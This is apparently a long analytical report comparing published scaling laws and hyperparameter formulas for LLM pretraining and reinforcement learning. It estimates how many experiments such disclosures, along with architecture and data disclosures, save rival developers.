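The differences in the exponents are harder to explain. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the smallest Llama 3 model, Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.0017 and OpenEuroLLM's rule gives 0.0004. After adjusting for the schedule, the two rates still differ by a factor of about 2.5. Both formulas are far outside their fitted range here, because StepFun's fit stopped at 100 billion tokens and OpenEuroLLM's at 300 billion. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens, so they would most need a reliable formula at this scale.

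### What a wrong learning rate costs

Loss is nearly flat around the best settings, so even a large disagreement about the learning rate can have a modest effect. StepFun's test with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens gives the best public measurements of this. Li and colleagues report how far above the lowest loss each formula's settings ended. The last column uses Epoch AI's refit to convert that gap into an equivalent reduction in training text.

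| Formula | Learning rate | Loss above the best | Equivalent loss of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.00035 | 0.95% | 26% |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 0.0008 | 0.93% | 25% |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.0021 | 0.37% | 11% |
| Step Law | 0.0016 | 0.09% | 3% |

OpenAI's formula gave a learning rate about a fifth of Step Law's and DeepSeek's gave one about half of it, yet each raised the loss by slightly less than 1%. The formulas also recommended different batch sizes, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

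Suppose OpenEuroLLM's learning rate of 0.0004 is right for a team's 1.713-billion-parameter model. Step Law's rate of 0.0008 would then be twice as high as it should be. If using it raised the loss by about 1%, that would be equivalent to training on 19% less text. The rate of 0.0018 from Porian and colleagues would be about four times too high. In the HSE experiments, rates that far off led to a median loss penalty of 3.6%, which would be equivalent to losing half the text. That figure probably overstates the danger, because the HSE models were tiny and their batch sizes were wrong too.

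A team can reduce the risk by copying a learning rate and batch size together. In StepFun's test, the pair from Porian and colleagues came within 0.37% of the best result. The same learning rate with a batch a quarter as large could do much worse.

### Disagreement about how settings change with data

Step Law raises the learning rate as training data grows, but other researchers have concluded that the rate should fall or stay the same. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, collected these conflicting conclusions and offered a partial explanation based on weight decay.

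They trained a 164-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, with five learning rates and five values of weight decay. After enough updates, runs with the same product of learning rate and weight decay followed nearly the same loss curve. Two runs' curves overlapped even though one run had one-eighth the learning rate and eight times the weight decay of the other.

StepFun held weight decay at 0.1 throughout its main experiments. If the product of learning rate and weight decay matters most, a team with a different weight decay may need a different learning rate even when everything else matches. When the Tsinghua-led team tuned both settings, the best learning rate hardly changed as the amount of data grew, while the best weight decay fell. They tested only one model size, so their results don't show how the learning rate should change as models grow.

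The same researchers challenged the rule that batch size should grow with data. They compared batches of about 0.5 million and 8.4 million tokens and found that the larger batch never reached a lower loss than the smaller one. They suspect that rules like Step Law fail at large batch sizes because they were fitted to batches of less than about 2 million tokens.

The warning about extrapolation is fair, but the experiment doesn't contradict Step Law. For 100 billion tokens, Step Law gives a batch size of 1.1 million tokens, much closer to the smaller batch than to the larger one. It gives 8.4 million only for about 3.5 trillion tokens. The researchers would have needed to train for much longer, or try a batch size between their two, to test the rule.

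They also found that starting with the small batch and switching to the large one partway through gave much better results than using the large batch from the start. A formula that returns a single batch size leaves out this option.

### Yandex's comparison with Laguna

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a much larger model, a mixture of experts with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active on each token. Yandex trained it on 17.5 trillion tokens. To choose the learning rate and batch size, the team ran its own experiments, training models with about 5 billion and 10 billion total parameters on 100 billion to 600 billion tokens.

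Among the public reports Yandex reviewed, only Poolside's Laguna report gave an explicit formula for the best learning rate. Yandex evidently did not count DeepSeek's formulas or Step Law, which would have been hard to compare anyway because both assume the AdamW optimizer, while Yandex and Poolside used Muon. The two companies' schedules differed, so Yandex doubled Laguna's prediction to make it roughly comparable, but warned that this was not a general conversion.

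| Basis for the prediction | Learning rate at a batch of 33 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Laguna's formula, doubled | 0.00032 |
| Yandex's fit, original validation text | 0.00051 |
| Yandex's fit, revised validation text | 0.00082 ± 0.00021 |

The last two rows differ only in the text on which Yandex measured the loss, and changing that text raised the predicted rate by 60%. The team first used the usual method of measuring loss on documents held out from the training data, then tested the result with two runs of 2 trillion tokens. If the predicted batch size was near the best, halving it and adjusting the learning rate should not have helped, but doing so raised the average benchmark score from 63.98% to 64.44%. Scores improved on 10 benchmarks, worsened on one and showed no significant difference on 48.

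The gain was small, but it led the Yandex team to check whether a lower loss meant a better model, by ranking models by loss and by benchmark score. The two rankings agreed only 42% of the time when the team measured loss on held-out training documents. Agreement rose to 87% with selected web pages, 93% with benchmark data and 94% with selected code. No single dataset was clearly best, so the team averaged the predictions from several.

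StepFun fitted Step Law to training loss, and OpenEuroLLM used a held-out part of a general web dataset. A team that copies either learning-rate formula may not get the settings that produce the best benchmark scores, even if it matches the whole training setup.

The tests used a lot of compute. If the test models were as large as the final one, each 2-trillion-token run took about 11% as much as the main phase of training. Copying Laguna's formula would have saved at most the fitting runs, because a careful team would still have wanted a long test. Yandex also found that values inside its expert layers grew out of control, a failure that can't be predicted from a formula for the best learning rate. It had to add a stabilizing term to the training objective before it could use the predicted rate.

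### What run-level data adds

StepFun and OpenEuroLLM published losses for individual runs as well as formulas. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, used both collections to look for a cheaper way to find the best batch size. StepFun's method needs a full sweep of batch sizes for each amount of data, and then uses only the best one. Schaipp kept the other results as well, by fitting

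L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

where M is the batch size in tokens and K the number of updates. Because M × K equals the number of training tokens, a larger batch leaves fewer updates. Minimizing the loss for a fixed number of tokens makes the best batch size proportional to D^(γ/(β+γ)).

On StepFun's data, this exponent was 0.566, almost the same as Step Law's 0.571. Schaipp then kept only two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of model and data, which left 28% of the results. The table compares the two methods by extending their formulas to 15 trillion tokens, where Step Law itself recommends a batch of 19 million tokens.

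| Batch sizes kept per combination | Schaipp's method | Fitting only the best batch sizes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 million | 9 million |
| Three | 21 million | 8 million |
| Two | 17 million | 2 million |

Schaipp held out the runs with the most data at each model size as a test set. That alone changed the direct fit from 19 million to 9 million, even with every batch size included. Step Law's batch-size exponent therefore depends heavily on a few of StepFun's longest runs, a dependence that a reader with only the formula could not have discovered.

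Schaipp's method is probably more useful to a frontier rival than Step Law's constants. The rival can apply it to its own architecture and train about a quarter as many models, or reuse old runs with poorly chosen batch sizes. However, on StepFun's data, Schaipp's fit put the irreducible loss at about zero, which is impossible for human language. The fit predicts good batch sizes but does not correctly describe the limits of scaling.

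Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, used run-level data for a different purpose. They wanted a loss formula that also works when a team trains repeatedly on the same text. Their version limits the loss to a range between the irreducible loss E and L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ

D is the number of distinct tokens, and T is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model so large for its data that it memorizes the data. When h is small and no text repeats, the formula behaves much like Chinchilla's.

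Bryant and Liu tested it on five published collections of language-model runs. They fitted each formula to about 90% of the runs and used it to predict the loss of the tenth that used the most compute. The errors below are typical relative errors.

| Collection | Results used | Error, Chinchilla's form | Error, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Chinchilla runs | 245 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Runs with repeated text | 232 | 9.3% | 6.0% |
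| Runs with up to 640 tokens per parameter | 35 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Porian and colleagues' runs with OpenAI's schedule | 238 | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| StepFun's later Farseer runs | 400 | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The third row is weak evidence because the test covered only four results. In the other collections, the new form consistently predicted expensive runs better. Bryant and Liu did not have to train any of these models. Their own experiments, mostly on images, physics problems and short stories, took 206 hours on one type of mid-range chip.

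For Chinchilla, Bryant and Liu had to rely on values that Epoch AI had read off DeepMind's chart. OpenAI's 2020 data aren't public, so they used runs by Porian and colleagues instead. Bryant and Liu warn that the fitted constants depend on the architecture, the training recipe and even how a team counts parameters, and they advise teams to refit the formula for each new setup. Other developers therefore get an equation to try and a way to test it, but they still have to train the models themselves.

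### Which experiments teams avoided

The clearest saving came from knowing the shape of a sweep's results in advance. OpenEuroLLM's researchers cite Step Law among the earlier work showing that loss forms a bowl around the best learning rate and batch size. Knowing this, they could fit a surface to a coarse grid instead of searching closely for the bowl's lowest point. They used at least 15 settings per combination, where StepFun had used roughly 100. At 100 settings, their sweep would have cost about $2 million instead of about $300,000.

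The $1.7 million difference is an upper limit on the saving. OpenEuroLLM could have found the bowl shape with a few cheap sweeps of its smallest model, then used a coarse grid for the rest. It also knew in advance which learning rates were plausible, but any team that had read the settings in other developers' model reports would have known that too.

Published equations also saved time on analysis. The HSE team started with the form of Step Law and had to estimate only the constants. For its loss predictions, OpenEuroLLM borrowed an equation from *Skaling*, which lets the effects of model size and data depend on each other:

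L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On the largest model, the equation had a typical error of 0.006 in loss, compared with 0.017 for Chinchilla's form. Trying the equation took no additional training runs.

All the teams repeated the experiments that determine the constants, varying the learning rate and batch size on their own data at several model sizes and training lengths. This was reasonable because the best settings depend on the schedule, weight decay, optimizer and the text used to measure loss. The chance that a result is portable (p in the formula from the first section) seems high for the form of an equation and low for its constants.

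Teams probably repeat sweeps less often than the public record suggests. A team that copies Step Law and gets a satisfactory model has little reason to write a paper about its learning rate. Such teams are probably small, and a published formula saves them the most. None of the developers described here is at the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their sweeps, so there is no comparable evidence of whether Step Law or OpenEuroLLM's data saved them any experiments.

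## Published scaling curves for reinforcement learning

The formulas so far describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining, the model writes several answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers usually track the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct. It can't exceed 100% and often levels off well below that, so a power law for next-token loss doesn't apply directly.

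In 2024 OpenAI published an RL scaling chart for its o1 model but gave no formula. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gave much more detail, including a fitted curve, comparisons of design choices and a full recipe.

### The o1 chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 12, 2024) introduced o1, a model trained through RL to reason at length before answering. Its two charts show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students, rising with training compute and with the compute used to answer each question. OpenAI gave no fitted constants or recipe. It said only that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those of pretraining.

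Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, which many people misread, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If gaining the first 15 points takes ten times the starting compute, gaining the next 15 takes a hundred times the starting compute.

OpenAI's o1 announcement didn't save rivals any hyperparameter sweeps, but it showed that the RL approach worked. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Trying the approach was inexpensive. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $200,000. DeepSeek released the related R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's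 announcement, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called it the true replication of o1.

In June 2026 an OpenAI employee questioned the o1 disclosure, and others replied that the ideas were already public. They were right about the training method. DeepSeek published GRPO, the algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024. GRPO has the model answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. So DeepSeek was already using RL to improve mathematical reasoning seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and the announcement did not explain how to do it.

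The evidence that RL could produce such a large jump was new, but OpenAI would have revealed most of it just by releasing the model, since anyone could give o1-preview hard problems and compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The training chart also showed that accuracy was still rising smoothly with compute, which would help a rival decide how much to spend. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* described the amount of information released as substantial at the time, though much of what it listed concerned performance, safety testing and use. OpenAI withheld o1's raw chains of thought, the material a rival could have used most directly, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons.

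### The ScaleRL formula

Khatri and colleagues, many of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. At $2 an hour that would be $800,000, and these newer chips probably cost more. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C chip-hours of RL, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the number of chip-hours needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

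The team measured R on 1,000 math problems held out of the training set, with 16 answers per problem. The table gives the fitted values for four runs with the team's recipe, ScaleRL. The last column follows from the formula.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | C_mid | B | Share of the gain after 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 97% |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 66% |
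| Longer answers | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 66% |
| Larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 90% |

The standard run used 768 answers per update, each up to about 14,000 tokens long. The second run raised the batch to 2,048 answers, and the third raised the length limit to about 32,000 tokens. The larger model was Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 family.

The researchers also tried a power law that approaches a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Fitting it to the period from 1,500 to 50,000 hours of their longest run gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the pass rate leveled off near 65%.

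### The extrapolation tests

That longest run was also the main test of the formula. The team fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the earliest 1,500, then continued training to 100,000. The new results followed the predicted curve closely. So did Scout's results when the team fitted the curve to its first 16,000 hours and extended the run to 45,000.

The 100,000-hour test was less demanding than its length suggests. With the fitted values for larger batches, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and would reach 98% after 100,000, so the formula predicted a further rise of at most 3 percentage points. The researchers put the error margin for the ceiling at 2 points, based on three repeated runs of the standard recipe. The Scout test was harder, with a predicted rise of up to nearly 6 points. Together the tests are good evidence that ScaleRL stays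 stable in long runs and levels off where expected, but weaker evidence that a team can find the ceiling from a short run that is still climbing steeply.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

The more useful result for a rival is which design choices raise the ceiling and which mainly change how quickly a model approaches it. Khatri and colleagues first compared options in runs of about 4,000 hours. RL often uses separate software for writing answers and for training, and small rounding differences between the two can distort the updates. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision to fix this raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. A compute multiplier can't express such a gain, because no amount of compute would take the old method to 61%.

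A loss function called CISPO also raised the ceiling. It limits how much weight a token gets in an update when the model has changed since it generated the answer. How the team averaged the loss over answers and scaled the rewards mostly affected efficiency.

The sorting depends on the rest of the setup. In 16,000-hour runs that each removed one component from the finished recipe, nearly all the variants reached the same ceiling to within 2 points. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it helped again on Scout. A rival with a well-built system may therefore gain much less than 9 points from the fix.

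A rival would want the curve as well as the list of good choices, because the best choice can depend on the length of the run. Batch size is an example. If both models start with a pass rate of 20%, the model trained with the standard batch reaches 60% after 16,000 hours, compared with 49% for the larger batch. The larger batch overtakes it only at about 45,000 hours. A newcomer with 10,000 hours available should therefore keep the standard batch, but a frontier rival that relied on short trials would choose that batch too, even though the larger one is better for a long run.

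Copying ScaleRL would spare a newcomer many of these comparisons. A single run of 16,000 chip-hours costs at least $32,000 and takes about eight days on the 80 chips the team used. A frontier rival has its own recipe, but could use the curve-fitting method to stop weak candidates early. It could also test the precision fix or CISPO with a few runs, without adopting Meta's data or model. MiniMax had described both ideas in June 2025, before ScaleRL used them. Khatri and colleagues added evidence about which published ideas mattered and how they worked together. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* called their work the first definitive paper on the subject and praised it partly for showing how much compute top performance requires.

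### Rival curves

Other researchers have fitted different equations to RL. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They found that the error rate, 1 minus the pass rate, fell as a power law:

log(error rate) = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

Here k is the learning efficiency, which grows with model size N but levels off, and E is a constant for each model size. With constants fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, the equation closely predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's efficiency. Its form also fitted Llama 3 models. But the equation implies that the error rate eventually falls to zero, which amounts to fixing the ceiling at 100%, and the long ScaleRL run is evidence against doing that.

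Over a short range of compute, different equations can fit almost equally well. For the larger-batch run in the table, again starting at 20%, we can compare the sigmoid with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, tangent to the sigmoid at its midpoint. At 20,000 hours, the line gives a pass rate of 54% and the sigmoid gives 53%. At 100,000 hours, the line gives 84% and the sigmoid gives 63%.

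Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose the straight line because most of their runs ended well before the curve flattened, too early to estimate a ceiling reliably. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to play chess, then used RL on chess puzzles. Pretraining loss was a good predictor of performance after a given amount of RL, although models with equal pretraining loss can differ in capability. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Khatri and colleagues' formula can't give such an allocation, because it holds the starting model fixed.

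Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct independent test of the two curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included code leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions held up well on mathematics benchmarks but were less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on problems from the same collection as the training data, so they largely did not test for this weakness.

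Cheng, Huang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of RL, both equations are good approximations over a limited range. So a close fit to the early part of a run is weak evidence for either equation.

The sigmoid has also worked for at least one other task. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted it to models that learn to prove theorems, and the fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers randomly dropped half of the data points. But *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studied the game Craftax, found that the best results did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training, and argued that no scaling law will hold for arbitrary RL environments. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats the equations from Khatri and Tan as a way to interpret results, not as universal laws, which seems right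 for now.

In ScaleRL, changing the number of answers per problem between 8 and 32 had little effect on the curves when the total batch was held fixed, though Khatri and colleagues warned that clearer differences might appear with much larger batches. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) refines this result by testing up to 2,048 answers per problem, in experiments that took about 120,000 hours on H200 chips. The best number rose with the compute budget and then levelled off, at 512 in one setting. That level depended on the model and the problems, so another team could copy the trend but not the exact number.

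### Who has used the recipe

Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the documentation for its free training library TRL, gives newcomers settings that partially reproduce the ScaleRL recipe. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five runs on Tinker, a hosted training service. The runs used CISPO, generated answers in parallel with training, and dropped problems on which every answer got the same score. ScaleRL includes all three features, but the Nemotron paper credits CISPO to MiniMax, so the overlap doesn't show that ScaleRL saved anyone an experiment.

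Small teams may not need such a detailed recipe. *JustRL* (2025) trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters using nearly plain GRPO, and the same fixed settings worked for both. Training took about 15 days on 32 chips, or roughly 11,500 chip-hours. But when Khatri and colleagues tried a GRPO recipe on their 8-billion-parameter model, training became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours on faster chips, so the simple approach may not stay stable in larger runs.

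Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) discloses much less about the company's own flagship. It charts pass rates rising in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps, but gives no coefficients or recipe. As with o1, rivals learned that more RL still improved results, but not how to build a training system that stays stable for so long.

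## What architecture and data disclosures save by comparison

Developers also publish details of their architectures and training data, and a rival may gain more from these than from a scaling law. The saving depends on what the rival would otherwise spend to find the result, whether the result works in the rival's own setup, and whether the rival could have learned it another way, such as by inspecting a released model.

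### The cost of finding each result

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The table converts some of these totals to dollars at the chip price used earlier.

| Result | Kind | FLOP | Cost |
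|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Architecture | 4.0 × 10^19 | $90 |
| RMSNorm, which keeps internal values in a stable range | Architecture | 1.4 × 10^20 | $300 |
| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory | Architecture | 1.9 × 10^21 | $4,300 |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which also saves memory | Architecture | 1.6 × 10^23 | $350,000 |
| Removing duplicate lines from web text | Data | 2.8 × 10^21 | $6,200 |
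| Finishing training on high-quality text | Data | 1.3 × 10^23 | $280,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Scaling law | 1.1 × 10^23 | $240,000 |
| Llama 3 scaling laws | Scaling law | 6.6 × 10^22 | $150,000 |

The Chinchilla total is about a quarter of the rougher estimate given earlier, which assumed an average size for the runs. The scaling laws still took hundreds of times as much compute as the architecture changes that needed the least, and about as much as the architecture and data results that needed the most.

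These totals leave out failed and preliminary experiments. The omission probably matters most for architecture, because a lab may test many designs for each one it keeps, whereas nearly every run in a scaling sweep adds a point to the fit.

Data research can also cost far more than the table suggests. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes training over 70 test models to design one pipeline for filtering web text, which took about 80,000 hours on H100 chips, or $160,000 at $2 an hour. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a larger study of how to select training text, used about 1.2 million H100 hours, or $2.4 million. Barnett's figure for finishing training on high-quality text comes from the same study, but is less than an eighth of that total at the utilization assumed earlier. StepFun's sweep for Step Law cost almost $2 million, so the largest public studies of data and of hyperparameters cost about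 the same.

### What rivals can learn without being told

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see its architecture, because software needs that information to run the model. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report from the small AI company Magic, explains how the company counted the active parameters in competitors' models by reading the headers of the downloaded files. The configuration file for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code names DeepSeek-V3's architecture, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The weights don't show the learning rate, the batch size or the training text, and developers of closed models keep the architecture hidden too.

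Moonshot's use of DeepSeek's design is the best-documented case of a strong laboratory benefiting from an architecture disclosure. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the model's architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Shaowei Liu, a Moonshot engineer, wrote that the company ran many scaling experiments on alternatives before training K2, and that none beat DeepSeek's design. Moonshot therefore kept the design and adjusted four settings. It raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, following its own scaling law for sparsity, and halved the number of attention heads to limit the compute needed to run the model.

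The disclosure gave Moonshot a strong design to compare against, which DeepSeek had already tested at full scale, though Moonshot still had to run those experiments. Moonshot was also changing the optimizer and the number of parameters, and did not want to add a third untested change. Developers that release their weights have continued to borrow designs from one another. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3 compresses its expert layers in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

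A description of training data is much harder to use. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model from Meta's report, which described each of the seven sources in roughly one paragraph. The team had to guess which snapshots of the web Meta had used and how the classifier that removed low-quality pages worked, because the report didn't give those details. The team also removed Books3, a collection of books, because of copyright problems.

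The RedPajama team's 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below LLaMA's on a standard set of tests. Differences in the data may explain only part of the gap, because the team's older chips didn't support the number format that modern recipes use to keep training stable, and the team had to lower the learning rate. But later teams could use the finished dataset instead of repeating the work of building it. Developers including Ai2, Salesforce and Snowflake used RedPajama data in their own models.

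### Data against model recipes at small scale

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) measured how much of the progress in pretraining came from data and how much from models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text dataset, from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens) to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

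The researchers trained models using combinations of recipes and data collections at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They compared benchmark scores rather than loss because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data.

At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 over the 2019 data, and the newest recipe gave 3.7 over the 2019 recipe. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. In a grid of all 49 combinations at a slightly smaller budget, the sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and another for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute gains overlap. Using the newest data and recipe together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15 times over six years, far less than the 44 times obtained by multiplying the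 separate gains.

The recipe figure combines architecture with the optimizer, initialization, learning-rate schedule and other hyperparameters, so an architecture disclosure alone would probably have been worth less than 3.7. The figure also leaves out much of the value of scaling formulas. Patel and Han searched for the best model size for every combination and tuned the learning rates themselves for all but one recipe, so old recipes weren't held back by their period's allocation rules or by badly chosen learning rates. For the exception, OLMo-2, they used the good settings for small models that its developer, Ai2, had published, so in this one case a published rule replaced a sweep.

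They also give reasons why data may matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from careful filtering, while a large one can absorb lower-quality text with less harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer of a large model would have to train on the same documents dozens of times.

Model improvements may matter more at scale. Patel and Han argue that these improvements mainly made larger training runs possible, by preventing instability and memory shortages. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (Beren, 2026) sets out this view. Their experiment also couldn't measure gains from longer contexts or from making the finished model cheaper to run. It left out synthetic data and text written by human experts, so it may have missed important data improvements too.

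These reservations apply to newcomers as well as frontier laboratories. A run of 10^19 FLOP costs about $22 at the earlier chip price, and the newcomer's $10 million run in the first section's example would use over 400,000 times as much compute. *DataComp-LM* provides some evidence from larger runs, between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the study claimed a tenfold gain for its own dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Better data therefore still seems valuable well above Patel and Han's scale, though the gain depends heavily on which datasets a team compares.

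### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimizer or the way it encodes word positions, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They did not test changes to the data. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together with the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, the changes improved it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

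The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. Loss above an irreducible 1.9 fell with compute C as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to come within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5. For a transformer with older components, loss fell at nearly the modern rate, as C^(−0.089), so improvements to transformers since 2017 cut the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every scale tested.

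Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave the following multipliers. The last column measures shares on a logarithmic scale, so the shares add when the multipliers are multiplied together.

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From OpenAI's allocation rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
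| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The figure for Chinchilla is within Ho and colleagues' estimated range of 1.75 to 4, and it matches Patel and Han's figure for model recipes only by coincidence.

The total is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer had about 29 million parameters and took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train by the 6ND formula, about 65,000 times less than the budget in the table. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to between 485 and 35,860, although the two largest changes still account for most of it. The finding that the advantage of transformers grows with compute is much more certain than the figure of 352.

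The allocation rule shows a similar pattern for a different reason. OpenAI fitted its rule to small training runs, where it recommends models of about the right size. But the recommended size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while the best size grows as about C^0.51. OpenAI's rule makes the model 1.7 times too large at 10^21 FLOP, 4.6 times at 10^23 and over 12 times at 10^25, according to Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula. Loss changes little near the best size, so a small error in size wastes little compute, but a large one can waste most of the budget.

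The table gives the compute multiplier from switching to the better rule. One column uses the formula Gundlach and colleagues published, and the other repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's refit and the version of OpenAI's rule used earlier.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Multiplier, Gundlach and colleagues | Multiplier, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | $22 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10^21 | $2,200 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
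| 10^23 | $225,000 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 10^25 | $22 million | 46 | 7.7 |

Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's original constants, which Epoch AI later corrected, and a version of OpenAI's rule that recommends even larger models, so the refit is the better guide. Switching from OpenAI's rule to the correct one would save a team about $2 at 10^19 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP, it could cut the cost of reaching the same loss from $22 million to about $3 million.

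Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes many past improvements in pretraining as scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large compute budgets more than small ones. Scale dependence also means that a newcomer's small experiments may not show which disclosures will matter most in its large run.

### A scaling law that recommends an architecture

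Some scaling laws also disclose architecture. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to find out how a mixture-of-experts model's design affects its efficiency. Such a model can hold many more parameters without more computation per token. The researchers measured the benefit as a compute multiplier relative to a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

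The multiplier depends mainly on the activation ratio A, the share of experts that each token uses, and on training compute C. Granularity, G, matters less. It is higher when a model divides its experts into a larger number of smaller ones. With the published constants, and leaving out a negligible term, the law is

multiplier = (A + 0.0163)^x

x = 1.23 − 0.0761 · log₁₀C − 0.117 · log₂G + 0.0167 · (log₂G)²

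For a training budget of 10^22 FLOP, an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, x is 1.23 − 1.674 − 0.419 + 0.215, or about −0.65. Raising 0.0473 to that power gives a multiplier of 7.2. The same design gives about 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP, so this advantage also grows with compute. Based on earlier literature, Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant multiplier of 2 for mixtures of experts, so they may have underestimated the contribution of mixtures of experts.

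A rival can use the law to choose a design before training anything. The last two terms are lowest when G is about 11, so moderately small experts work best. At the same budget and activation ratio, coarse experts with a granularity of 2 would give a multiplier of only 5.3. Under the law, using a smaller share of the experts is always better, but the law covers only arithmetic, not the memory and communication that additional experts require. A developer has to work out how small a share is practical on its own hardware.

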